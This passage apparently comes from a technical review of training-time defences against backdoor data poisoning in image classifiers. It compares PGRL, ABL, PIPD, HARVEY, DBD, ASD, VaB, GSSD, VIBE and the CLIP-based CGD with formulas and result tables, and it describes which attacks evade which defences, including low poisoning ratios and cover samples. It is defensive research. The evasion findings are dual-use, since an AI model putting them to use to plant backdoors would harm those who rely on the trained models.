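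ABL works if the network learns the trigger before the content, whereas PGRL's label check works in the opposite case. Cover samples therefore defeat ABL and help the label check. Guo and colleagues used ABL to isolate the 5% of samples with the lowest loss. This caught 95% of the Pattern poisons at a poisoning ratio of 5%, but only 2% of them at 0.3%, and none of the AdapBlend poisons at either ratio. A random 5% of the samples would have included about 5% of the poisons.

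A low poisoning ratio also causes problems for related methods. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a branch to the network meant to absorb the backdoor. With two simple attacks at a ratio of 1%, the branch still absorbed most of the backdoor, but also some easily learned features of clean images, which lowered clean accuracy.

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, try to correct ABL's mistakes with a second source of evidence. Their method, PIPD, takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean. It looks for channels, the separate outputs of a network layer, that respond much more strongly to the first group than to the second. The score for channel i is

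dᵢ = (highest response in the suspect group) − (μᵢ + 3σᵢ),

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's response in the clean group. PIPD adds up each sample's responses in the highest-scoring channels and splits the dataset in two at a suitable value. It then adds the newly identified clean samples to the clean group and repeats the procedure, eight times in all.

Chen, Wu and Zhou tested PIPD mostly on attacks with a 5% poisoning ratio and reported an average TPR of 99.95% and an FPR of 0.06%, compared with 90.6% and 1.1% for ABL. PIPD still worked when 80% of the initial suspect group was clean, though that leaves about 100 poisons in a group of 500. Guo and colleagues tested it with 150 poisons in the dataset, starting from ABL's 2,500 isolated samples, of which only about three were poisoned. PIPD caught none of the Pattern or AdapBlend poisons, and they found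 that it defends against AdapBlend only if the cover samples are left out.

HARVEY, a method that Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, developed, is close to a mirror image of PGRL's loop. It repeatedly trains a network on suspected poisons in order to find more of them:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and take the half with the lowest loss as suspects.
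2. Train a new network on the suspects and make it unlearn the other images.
3. Flag every image whose given label now gets a probability above one half.
4. Use the half of the flagged images with the lowest loss as the next suspects, and continue from step 2 with the same network.

The split stabilises after about ten rounds. By then the network recognises little except the backdoor, and it also flags many clean images of the target class. HARVEY therefore uses the network from the first round to return some of those clean images to the training set.

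Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a backdoor is much easier to learn than ten real classes, so a model of the poisons is more reliable than a model of the clean data. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HARVEY reduced the average attack success rate over six attacks to 0.9%, compared with 11.2% for ABL, and kept clean accuracy at 93.6%, compared with 88.5%. About a third of the images that HARVEY removed were clean. HARVEY needs no trusted samples, an advantage over PGRL, but its first split still relies on a low loss. Five of the six attacks used a 10% poisoning ratio and the sixth poisoned half of the target class, so these results don't show whether the method would work against 150 poisons or AdapBlend.

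### Weighting samples by their distance to trusted ones

PGRL's second component, feature-distance weighting, deals with attacks whose trigger the network learns early. It gives each training sample a weight between −1 and 1, based on how far the sample is from the trusted samples with the same label. Guo and colleagues first called it weighted cross-entropy, after its loss function.

PGRL updates the weights every five epochs. It takes the 2,048-number feature vectors of the whole training set and reduces them to ten numbers each with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. For each sample it then computes

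qᵢ = max N(fᵢ | μ, I), taken over the trusted samples μ of class yᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the sample's reduced vector, and N is the density of a normal distribution centred on μ with the same spread in every direction. In effect, qᵢ is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the nearest trusted sample of the given class.

PGRL sets a threshold τ that 90% of the samples exceed, and these get a weight of 1. For the rest the weight is

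wᵢ = 2 (qᵢ − q_min) / (τ − q_min) − 1,

where q_min is the lowest value in the dataset. The new weights are averaged with the old ones to avoid sudden jumps.

The weight falls steeply beyond the threshold. If τ corresponds to a distance of 2 and q_min is practically zero, a sample at a distance of 2.3 has a weight close to 0, one at 2.5 has −0.35, and one at 3 has −0.84.

PGRL multiplies each sample's loss by its weight. A negative weight reverses the training step, so the network unlearns the link between that image and its label. Unlearning stops once the network no longer predicts that label. PIPD uses the same stopping rule. Chen, Wu and Zhou compared PIPD's unlearning with ABL's, which lacks this rule, on the same isolated samples. ABL's clean accuracy dropped sharply as the attack success rate fell, while PIPD's stayed high.

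The threshold puts 10% of the samples below full weight even if the dataset is clean. In CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images. At a poisoning ratio of 0.3%, only 150 training images are poisoned, so at least 4,850 of those 5,000 are clean.

On its own, the weighting caught 98% of the Pattern poisons at a ratio of 5% and 99% at 0.3%. This fits the earlier finding that a network that has learned a trigger puts the triggered images in a separate cluster. A patched truck labelled "deer" then lies far from the trusted deer, even though the network classifies it as a deer. The weighting also caught 91% and 97% of the Freq poisons, which the label check cannot detect.

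Against AdapBlend it caught 99% at the 5% ratio (2,500 poisons) but only 7% at 0.3% (150 poisons). Cover samples keep the poisons from forming a separate cluster only while the poisons are few. Qi and colleagues found that their attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned samples, even though they increased the number of cover samples in proportion. With that many poisons, the trigger is so common that the network learns a strong response to it anyway.

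### The two components together

In the full method, the weights apply only to samples that have passed the label check, but they can also help the check recover after the network has begun to learn the patch. At that point, a patched truck labelled "deer" may pass. If it lies far from the trusted deer, it gets a negative weight and the network starts to unlearn it. Once the patch no longer makes the truck look like a deer to the network, its pseudo-label should return to "truck" and the check should reject it.

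The table gives the true positive rates in per cent. The false positive rate was 5% or lower throughout.

| Defence | Pattern, 5% | Pattern, 0.3% | AdapBlend, 5% | AdapBlend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 1 |
| PIPD | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| Label check alone | 1 | 5 | 98 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighting alone | 98 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 91 | 97 |
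| PGRL | 99 | 100 | 96 | 86 | 93 | 93 |

PGRL is the only defence in the table without a failure. In all six cases its clean accuracy was above 91% and its attack success rate was below 2%. On AdapBlend at 0.3%, however, the combination caught fewer poisons than the label check alone, 86% compared with 95%. That is a difference of about 13 images out of 150, which may reflect variation between training runs. The 21 or so poisons that PGRL missed were too few to plant a working backdoor.

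One baseline, ESTI, does better than PGRL in this case. It splits the data and then trains the network to send the suspected samples to an extra "trap" class (Yu, Qi and colleagues, *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation*, 2025). In a table in the revised version of Guo and colleagues' paper, ESTI has a TPR of 99% on AdapBlend at 0.3%, which contradicts the paper's general statement that early-learning defences, the group to which ESTI belongs, fail there. ESTI probably does well because it splits the data with a benign model as well as backdoored ones, so it doesn't depend on early loss alone. The method in *Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense* (Shen et al., 2025) also combines loss with evidence about an image's content, and it needs no trusted samples.

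An attacker might try to evade both of PGRL's components by adding fewer cover samples than AdapBlend does. Qi and colleagues varied the number of cover samples while keeping 150 poisons. SPECTRE, a detector that looks for clusters, removed 67% of the poisons without cover samples, 45% with 50 and 7% with 150. A moderate number could therefore weaken the weighting, but might not slow the learning of the trigger enough to help the label check. In the simple model, 50 cover samples would still slightly outnumber the poisons among the admitted images, so the range of numbers that evades both components may be narrow. Guo and colleagues did not test this, and their adaptive attack keeps the labels true.

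### Other networks, attacks and datasets

Guo and colleagues also tested PGRL with three other network architectures, four more attacks and a larger dataset. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary training | PGRL |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Pattern | 93 / 100 | 93 / 3 |
| DenseNet121, Pattern | 92 / 100 | 91 / 6 |
| ViT-B-16, Pattern | 75 / 100 | 73 / 1 |
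| WaNet | 91 / 65 | 90 / 2 |
| Ultrasonic | 94 / 100 | 93 / 1 |
| Combat | 92 / 92 | 91 / 0 |
| Lotus | 92 / 95 | 92 / 1 |
| ImageNet, Pattern | 67 / 97 | 66 / 1 |

WaNet bends the image slightly. Ultrasonic adds a 21 kHz tone to recordings of spoken commands, so PGRL is not limited to images. Combat is a clean-label attack that generates a different trigger for each image. Lotus works only on images from one source class and uses several triggers for different parts of the data.

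These results are good, but the four further attacks all used a poisoning ratio of 5%, so they give little evidence of how the method performs at the low ratios that cause other defences to fail. The Combat test may also be easier than the original attack. The published trigger strength of 0.08 didn't produce a working backdoor in Guo and colleagues' set-up, so they raised it to 1.0. A stronger trigger probably moves the poisoned samples further from the trusted ones, which makes them easier to detect through the weighting.

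The loop adds little training time. On CIFAR-10, PGRL took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 for ordinary training, 4.6 for ABL and 9.2 for DBD. On ImageNet, it took 17.1 hours, compared with 15.6 for ordinary training. The ImageNet data had 540,000 images, or about 400 classes if they were the dataset's usual size. Accuracy fell by only one percentage point, so the class-balance constraint evidently did less damage here than we would calculate.

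## Relabelling suspected samples instead of deleting them

PGRL leaves rejected images out of training. But when an attacker adds a patch of a few pixels to a photograph of a truck and changes its label to "deer", the rest of the image is unchanged. A correct pseudo-label restores the label "truck", so the defender can train on the image instead of discarding it.

### What a relabelled poison adds

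Once the patched truck has the label "truck" again, it is no different from one of the attacker's cover samples. Training on it teaches the network that the patch can appear on something other than a deer. Sabolić and colleagues compare this effect to data augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that a network learns to ignore details that don't affect the class.

If an attacker adds 150 poisoned images and the defender finds and deletes 140 of them, the only patched images left are ten labelled "deer". Relabelling the 140 correctly instead keeps them in the training set as patched images with other labels, which can counteract the effect of the remaining ten. This gives fourteen cover samples per poisoned one, while three were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

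Relabelling also requires more accurate pseudo-labels than deletion does. If a truck with a trigger patch has been labelled "deer", a defender who deletes suspected images only needs the pseudo-label to differ from "deer", so "ship" works as well as "truck". Relabelling the truck as "ship" adds a false label, although the image still works against the link between the trigger and "deer". It is worse to relabel the patched truck as "deer", which restores the poison, or a genuine deer as "horse", which creates an error where deletion would only have lost one image.

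### Removing the labels of half the dataset

DBD, the defence by Huang and colleagues, is an early version of this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect images without their labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the output layers on all the given labels. The loss function is symmetric cross-entropy, a loss for noisy labels that widens the gap between poisoned and clean images.
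3. Keep the labels of the half of the images with the lowest loss, and discard the labels of the other half.
4. Train the whole network on both halves with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method. It guesses the class of each unlabelled image by averaging the network's predictions over several altered copies.

The frozen encoder places the patched truck among the other trucks, so the label "deer" gives it a high loss and the method removes that label. But most of the images that lose their labels are clean. With 2,500 poisons in CIFAR-10, the unlabelled half contains at least 22,500 clean images, a false positive rate of at least 47%. Huang and colleagues accept this because they only want the labelled half to contain as few poisons as possible.

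Deleting samples at that rate would discard nearly half of the good data, mostly unusual images. DBD discards only the labels of these images, and the network can predict most of those labels from the labelled half, so the defender can set a very cautious threshold.

In Huang and colleagues' ablation, a frozen encoder with output layers trained on all the labels had a clean accuracy of 82.3% under a patch attack. Tuning those layers further on the labelled half alone reduced it to 78.9%. The full method, which uses the other half without labels, reached 92.4%. Part of that gain comes from training the encoder as well, so the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the unlabelled images.

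### Recovering difficult clean images

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai et al., 2023) points out that step 2 of DBD trains on every false label and may already plant the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a different trigger for each image succeeded 100% of the time against DBD. The paper's defence, ASD, starts from ten verified images per class. It keeps one pool of images with labels and one without, and updates both throughout training.

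For the first 60 epochs, ASD adds the lowest-loss images of each class to the labelled pool, so that no class dominates while the pool is small. For the next 30 epochs, it adds the lowest-loss images from the whole dataset, regardless of class, so that it doesn't have to fill a quota for the target class with poisoned images.

By then the remaining unlabelled images are poisons and difficult clean images, and both have a high loss. ASD separates them by training a copy of the network for one epoch on all the given labels. The loss of poisoned images drops sharply in that epoch, while that of difficult clean images changes little. ASD discards the copy and moves the images with the smallest drop into the labelled pool. Clean accuracy was only about 80% without this last stage. The full method averaged 93.3% over six attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average attack success rate of 1.1%.

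When up to three of the verified images were poisoned, ASD still stopped all four attacks that Gao and colleagues tried. When four images were poisoned, two of the attacks succeeded about 99% of the time.

ASD's last stage assumes that the network learns poisoned samples quickly, but cover samples can prevent this. In tests by Sabolić and colleagues, the AdapBlend attack succeeded 64.9% of the time without a defence, 93.9% with ASD and 99.9% with DBD. Relabelling may explain why the attack succeeded more often with these defences. If the network has begun to learn the trigger, a cover sample that loses its true label "truck" can get the pseudo-label "deer" and then strengthen the backdoor instead of weakening it.

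### Keeping pseudo-labels away from the target class

VaB, from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, addresses this problem with a second network. The "victim" network trains only on images it classifies with great confidence, which are mostly poisoned, so it learns to respond to the trigger. The "beneficiary" network trains on the other images and later supplies pseudo-labels for the suspected ones. VaB then corrects each pseudo-label:

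corrected label = pseudo-label − victim's prediction, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose the beneficiary wrongly assigns a patched truck the pseudo-label "deer", with a weight of 1. If the victim's probability for "deer" is 0.98, the weight falls to 0.02 and the image has almost no influence. If the beneficiary assigns the correct pseudo-label, "truck", the weight stays nearly the same because the victim's probability for that class is low. This weighting does not require knowing the target class.

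Zhu and colleagues tested relabelling with and without the correction. Uncorrected pseudo-labels lowered WaNet's attack success rate from 25.2% to 1.2%, but raised that of a simple patch attack from 0.4% to 1.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the increase to poisoned samples that were relabelled as the target class. For an attack with a different trigger for each image, uncorrected relabelling lowered the rate from 50.0% to 28.8%, and the rate fell to 1.4% when VaB also corrected the pseudo-labels of the suspected images.

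The suspected images could also be ignored altogether. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) argue in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* that a well-chosen part of the clean data is enough to train an accurate network. Their method, ABCS, averages the entropy of the network's prediction for each image over many epochs, keeps the images about which the network stays uncertain, and trains a new network on those. It discards the poisons along with easy clean images, which add little to what the network learns from the rest.

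Entropy alone let through some poisons from subtler attacks such as WaNet. ABCS therefore also trains the uncertain images towards softened labels in each epoch, which keeps their entropy high and widens the gap between them and the rest. Zhao and Wressnegger report a negligible loss of accuracy and about the same total training time as an ordinary run. But this scheme has no relabelled images that contradict the trigger, so it depends on keeping almost every poison out of the chosen subset.

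### One density model per class

In their 2024 defence, which they call GSSD, Sabolić and colleagues compute explicit new labels instead of leaving them to semi-supervised training. GSSD trains a SimCLR encoder on the unlabelled images and then fits a separate density model to the feature vectors of each labelled class. The density model is a normalising flow, a network of reversible steps that turns the class's feature vectors z into values u with a standard normal distribution. The density follows from

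p(z) = p(u) |det ∂u/∂z|.

It is high where the class has many images and low where it has few. GSSD first uses these densities to look for target classes, with two tests:

- If trucks, frogs and ships carry the label "deer", the density model for "deer" also covers regions that belong to those classes. GSSD averages the log density that each class's model gives to images with other labels, and a high average marks a target class.
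- Strongly distorted images, such as Turner and colleagues' clean-label poisons, may lie far from every other class. GSSD marks a class as a target if more than about 5% of its images form a separate group to which all the other models give a density near zero.

Within a target class, it then ranks the images by the ratio

s(z) = p_y(z) / max p_y′(z), with the maximum over all classes y′ other than the given label y.

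A patched truck labelled "deer" has a low ratio because the truck model gives it a high density. GSSD relabels the most suspicious 15% of the class, keeps the least suspicious 30% and drops the rest. The new label is the class y′ with the highest density among all classes except the given one. GSSD does not relabel images that only the second test detects, since their labels are probably correct.

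If 5,000 images from other classes carry the label "deer", that class contains 10,000 images. GSSD keeps 3,000 of them, relabels 1,500 and drops 5,500. It trains a classifier on the 3,000 and all the images labelled as other classes, then fine-tunes it on the 1,500 relabelled images for two epochs at a low learning rate.

The table shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. AdapPatch is a variant of AdapBlend that uses small patches, and Blend puts a faint picture over the whole image.

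| Training | Patch | Blend | WaNet | AdapPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, given labels | 94.5 / 100.0 | 94.2 / 98.3 | 94.5 / 99.1 | 95.2 / 81.0 |
| The same, then fine-tuning on relabelled images | 93.6 / 1.5 | 92.0 / 1.3 | 94.0 / 3.5 | 94.3 / 8.0 |
| Filtered images only | 93.8 / 95.9 | 94.0 / 51.0 | 93.6 / 5.3 | 93.4 / 0.2 |
| Filtered and relabelled images together | 93.8 / 3.7 | 93.5 / 10.5 | 93.5 / 2.6 | 92.2 / 0.1 |
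| Filtered images, then fine-tuning on relabelled ones | 91.7 / 0.1 | 92.2 / 0.8 | 93.7 / 1.4 | 92.4 / 0.2 |

Filtering alone failed against the patch attack because a few poisons remained. Relabelling worked much better, removing most of the backdoor even from a network that had trained on every poison. The network did not achieve this by ceasing to predict the target class, "deer", although the fine-tuning images never carry that label. Doing so would have lowered clean accuracy by about ten points, and the largest drop in the table is about three.

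The new labels do not have to be correct. They matched the true class for 88% to 93% of the relabelled images in four attacks, but only for 42% with AdapPatch and 37% with AdapBlend. Those two attacks still ended with a success rate of about 0.2%. Training on a patched truck relabelled as "ship" still weakens the model's association between the patch and "deer".

Sabolić and colleagues attribute the low match to poisons that resemble clean images of the target class. Another reason may be that GSSD relabels a fixed 15% of the target class. With 500 poisons, the class has 5,500 images, and GSSD relabels 825 of them. At least 325 of those must be clean images, so their new labels are wrong. If the reported figure covers all the relabelled images, it could not exceed 61%.

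Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, GSSD had an average attack success rate of 0.5% and a clean accuracy of 92.6%. The figures were 0.6% and 93.9% on 30 ImageNet classes, and 0.2% and 94.8% on photographs of 30 people's faces.

GSSD's weak point is its search for target classes, since it changes nothing if it finds none. With only 50 patched images in CIFAR-10, the density of the "deer" class hardly changed, so GSSD missed the attack, which succeeded 99.1% of the time, the same rate as with no defence. DBD, which doesn't need to identify a target class, limited the same attack's success rate to 2.5%.

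### Treating the true label as a hidden variable

VIBE neither looks for a target class nor divides the dataset into clean and suspected images. It assumes that every image x has a true label l, which nobody observes, and a given label y, which may be false. The probability of the given label is then

p(y | x) = Σₗ p(y | l, x) p(l | x).

The first factor describes how true labels turn into given ones, and it accounts for the attacker's changes. The second, p(l | x), is the classifier the defender wants, and the defender keeps only this factor after training.

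Both factors use prototypes that VIBE learns during training. The encoder turns the image into a vector v of length 1. Each class has a clean prototype μₗ and a corrupted prototype η_y, and

p(l | x) ∝ exp(κ v · μₗ + ln πₗ),

p(y | l, x) ∝ exp(ν η_y · (μₗ + v)),

where πₗ is the assumed share of class l, and κ and ν are both 10 for CIFAR-10. A simpler version of VIBE leaves v out of the second formula, so that the chance of a false label depends only on the true class.

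Fitting p(y | x) to the given labels is not enough to find the true ones. If an image of a truck with a patch added is labelled "deer", either someone changed the label or the patch makes the image a deer and the label is correct. A backdoored classifier follows the rule that the patch means "deer", and it can fit the given labels perfectly. VIBE therefore starts from an encoder trained without labels, which places the image among other trucks and makes it easier to infer that the label was changed.

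Training follows the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between guessing the hidden values and updating the model. It rests on a lower bound that holds for any distribution q over the true labels:

ln p(y | x) ≥ Σₗ q(l) ln [ p(y | l, x) p(l | x) / q(l) ].

The E-step raises the bound by changing q, which serves as a soft pseudo-label. For a single image, the best q is proportional to the product Pₗ = p(y | l, x) p(l | x). VIBE also requires the pseudo-labels to match the class shares over the whole dataset and solves the resulting transport problem with Sinkhorn's algorithm. It gives the entropy term only 1/25 of its usual weight, so the solution has the form

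q(l) ∝ vₗ Pₗ²⁵,

where vₗ is one number per class that enforces the shares. The power of 25 makes the pseudo-labels almost certain. If P is 1.2 times as large for one class as for another, q is 95 times as large.

The M-step keeps q fixed and updates the encoder and the prototypes by gradient descent. It minimises, summed over the images,

−Σₗ q(l) ln p(l | x) − Σₗ q(l) ln p(y | l, x).

The first term trains the classifier on the pseudo-labels, and the second trains the model of how labels become false.

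### One image through both steps

A made-up example with two classes, "truck" and "deer", shows the calculation in the simpler version. The classes have equal shares, and the factors vₗ are left out. The patched truck labelled "deer" has a similarity of 0.8 to the clean truck prototype and 0.3 to the clean deer prototype, so the classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.993.

Suppose the corrupted prototypes currently imply a 0.018 probability that a true truck is labelled "deer" and a 0.998 probability that a true deer is labelled "deer". The table compares the patched truck with an odd-looking but genuine deer, whose similarities are 0.60 to "truck" and 0.55 to "deer".

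| Image, both labelled "deer" | p(truck given x) | p(deer given x) | P for truck | P for deer | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched truck | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.007 | truck |
| Odd-looking deer | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.011 | 0.377 | deer |

The plain prototype rule would flag both images. VIBE keeps the deer's label because it also treats the given label as evidence. With these numbers, VIBE relabels an image from "deer" to "truck" only if its similarity to "truck" is at least 0.40 higher than its similarity to "deer".

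In the M-step, the patched truck's first loss term is only 0.007, since the classifier already assigns it to "truck". The second is −ln 0.018, or about 4.0. The update therefore mostly changes the model of false labels, moving the corrupted "deer" prototype closer to the clean truck prototype. In a plot of the trained features, Sabolić and colleagues found the target class's corrupted prototype in the middle of all the classes, which is consistent with images of every class having carried the target label.

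This update makes the next E-step change labels more readily. If the attacker has relabelled 5,000 images drawn evenly from nine CIFAR-10 classes, about 11% of the trucks carry the label "deer". Once the model has learned that rate, the required lead falls from 0.40 to about 0.22. A wrong correction would reinforce itself in the same way.

### How well VIBE works

Sabolić and colleagues tested VIBE on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and "full" marks the version in which false labels also depend on the image. The Frequency attack hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, and the all-to-all attack gives triggered images of every class a false label instead of using one target label. The attacks poisoned 10% of the images, except for AdapPatch and AdapBlend (1%) and the clean-label attack (2.5%), for which VIBE uses a separate filter.

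| Attack | DBD | ASD | VaB | VIBE, simple | VIBE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Blend | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Frequency | 2.6 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| AdapPatch | 1.8 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| AdapBlend | 99.9 | 93.9 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 9.0 |
| Clean-label | 0.0 | 0.9 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| All-to-all | 0.6 | 2.2 | 92.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

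The full version had an average attack success rate of 3.2% and a clean accuracy of 94.3%, only 0.2 points below ordinary training. Sabolić and colleagues report that its attack success rate was more than 12 points lower than that of ABL, the best earlier defence, based on an average of 16.0% for ABL. But the eight rates they list for ABL average 12.2%, so the difference is nine points.

VIBE is weakest against AdapPatch and AdapBlend, and GSSD does better on both. In its own paper, GSSD held both attacks to about 0.2%, although its clean accuracy was about two points lower than VIBE's. GSSD probably does better because it never gives a suspected image its old label back, while VIBE treats that label as evidence and may keep it when the image's content is ambiguous. Better features largely solve the problem. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, VIBE held AdapBlend to 0.9%. It also held AdapPatch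 to almost zero, but that attack hardly worked on those features even without a defence.

VIBE's pseudo-labels matched 99% of the true labels on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is far above VIBE's clean accuracy of about 74%. Much of the difference probably comes from using the given labels, most of which are true, though test images are also harder than training images. A 99% match does not guarantee safety, since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and fewer poisons than that can plant a backdoor. The attacks' low success rates suggest that most of the remaining errors are not triggered images with the target label.

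The simple version of VIBE produced the ImageNet-1k result of 83.0% clean accuracy with frozen DINOv2 features, and the full version reached 81.3%. Against both versions, the attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on average, although one attack was designed to target many classes at once. On the same features, DBD had a clean accuracy of 81.6% and an average attack success rate of 1.0%, and an ordinary linear classifier had 78.8% and 3.7%. The attacks were fairly weak in this setting, since they rarely succeeded even against the linear classifier, so the test is better evidence that VIBE scales to 1,000 classes than that it resists strong attacks.

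VIBE adds little training time once its encoder has been pre-trained. On CIFAR-100, pre-training took 8.5 hours and VIBE itself took 0.9 hours, while DBD took 5.4 hours after the same pre-training. VaB, which needs no pre-training, took 2.7 hours in total.

The model of false labels also shows which classes the attacker relabelled and as what. In the simple version, the defender can read p(y | l) from the prototypes for every pair of classes. For the all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, a map of these values closely resembled the true pattern, and Sabolić and colleagues suggest using such maps to guide human inspection. The pattern would be much harder to see in a smaller attack. If 150 poisons come evenly from nine classes of 5,000 images, only 0.3% of the labels in each class are changed, and careless annotators could easily make that many errors.

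## Pseudo-labels from vision-language and language models

VIBE still learns what a deer looks like from images labelled "deer", and the attacker supplied some of those labels. A vision-language model can classify an image without any labels from the suspect dataset, because it learned from other data how words relate to pictures.

### Labelling images from class descriptions

Besides its image encoder, CLIP has one for text. Joint training on 400 million captioned images gives an image and its caption similar vectors. To label images with CLIP, the defender writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a truck". If v is the image's vector and tⱼ the vector of the description of class j, both of length 1, CLIP's probability for that class is

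p(j | x) = exp(100 tⱼ · v) / Σₗ exp(100 tₗ · v).

This is called zero-shot classification because the defender supplies no example images. The text vector replaces the class prototype, and false labels cannot shift it. Suppose the patched truck has a similarity of 0.28 to "truck", 0.22 to "deer", and much less to the other classes. CLIP then assigns "truck" about 400 times the probability of "deer".

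### Splitting the data with two scores

CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense (CGD), which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, introduced, gives each image the score

−ln p(y | x),

where y is the given label and p is CLIP's probability. The patched truck labelled "deer" scores 6.0. A genuine truck with similarities of 0.25 to "truck" and 0.26 to "ship" scores only 1.3, although CLIP's best guess for it is wrong. The score doesn't require CLIP to find the right class, only to consider the false label improbable.

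Clean-label poisons get low scores because their labels are correct, so CGD uses a separate test for them. It trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and, like ABL, treats an unusually low loss after five epochs as a sign that an image is poisoned.

CGD ranks all images by each score and splits the dataset as follows:

- The suspected set contains the 10% of images with the highest CLIP score and the 10% with the lowest loss.
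- The clean set contains the images that are outside both the top 20% by CLIP score and the bottom 20% by loss.
- CGD does not use the remaining images for retraining.

These shares do not depend on the poisoning ratio. On CIFAR-10, CGD flags between 5,000 and 10,000 images as suspect, depending on how much the two groups overlap. With 2,500 poisoned images, at least 2,500 of the flagged images are clean, and if there is no attack, all of them are clean. At poisoning ratios above 10%, the CLIP ranking can no longer place every mislabelled image in the suspect set.

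Xu and colleagues also give a conditional guarantee. If the CLIP rule misses a share α of mislabelled poisons, and the two rules flag shares β₁ and β₂ of the clean images, then together they miss at most α of those poisons and flag at most β₁ + β₂ of the clean images on average. In a sample of n poisons, the probability that the detected share falls more than ε below 1 − α is at most exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.05, this bound is about four in a million with 2,500 poisons, but 47% with 150. The guarantee also requires the scoring models to be independent of the images they score. CGD's classifier breaks this condition because it trains on those images.

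### Retraining with CLIP's probabilities

CGD fine-tunes the backdoored classifier with three losses instead of training a new network. The relearning loss is normal training on the clean set, and the unlearning loss lowers the probability of the given labels in the suspected set. The distillation loss moves the classifier's predictions for the suspected images towards CLIP's probabilities, which act as soft pseudo-labels. The table gives percentages averaged over the attack types on CIFAR-10.

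| Losses used | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| Relearning | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Distillation | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Relearning and unlearning | 93.0 | 53.5 |
| Relearning and distillation | 92.9 | 13.5 |
| All three | 93.1 | 0.1 |

Training further on clean images hardly weakened the backdoor, because nothing in those images counters the link between the trigger and the target label. Adding CLIP's labels for the suspected images accounted for most of the reduction, which agrees with GSSD's results for relabelled poisons.

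Xu and colleagues compared CGD with eight other defences against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. They used a poisoning ratio of 5%, except for clean-label attacks, for which they state a ratio of 50%, presumably of the target class. The table shows attack success rates (%) for four of the attacks and the average over all eleven.

| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | PIPD | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
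| Patch | 93.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 96.9 | 81.2 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| CTRL | 95.9 | 2.4 | 57.8 | 12.6 | 0.1 |
| FLIP | 99.2 | 99.6 | 1.6 | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| Average of eleven | 97.2 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 20.3 | 0.2 |

Average clean accuracy was 93.2% with CGD and 91.7% without a defence. CGD also kept the average attack success rate at or below 1.0% on CIFAR-100, the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset and a subset of ImageNet. An outside labeller should catch FLIP's poisons easily, but CGD has to find CTRL's clean-label poisons through the classifier's loss.

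Splitting and fine-tuning took 158 seconds after 997 seconds of ordinary training. DBD, which trains its own encoder, took about seven and a half hours in the same comparison.

Two further attacks targeted CGD itself. One was a clean-label attack that masked random parts of a faint trigger to keep the loss from falling, and it succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. The other mixed features of two classes in one image and labelled it as a third. CLIP split its probability between the two classes in the image but still gave the third a low probability, and the attack succeeded at most 1.2% of the time.

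### Labelling errors become false alarms

A defender could also use CLIP directly, either as the final classifier or to produce labels to compare with the given ones. Sabolić and colleagues included a zero-shot classifier in their tests of VIBE on frozen DINOv2 features. The table gives clean accuracy and average attack success rate in per cent. The VIBE results are for its simple version.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | Zero-shot attack success | VIBE accuracy | VIBE attack success |
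|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 99.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.1 | 0.4 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-1k | 69.0 | 0.1 | 83.0 | 0.0 |

The zero-shot classifier never trains on the poisoned data, so it cannot learn the backdoor. The few times the attack succeeds are probably ordinary mistakes. The classifier is less accurate because it ignores the given labels, most of which are correct, although some of the gap may come from the different encoder. Ignoring the labels can still be better than trusting them all. On CIFAR-100, a linear classifier trained on the poisoned labels with DINOv2 features had an accuracy of only 60.6%.

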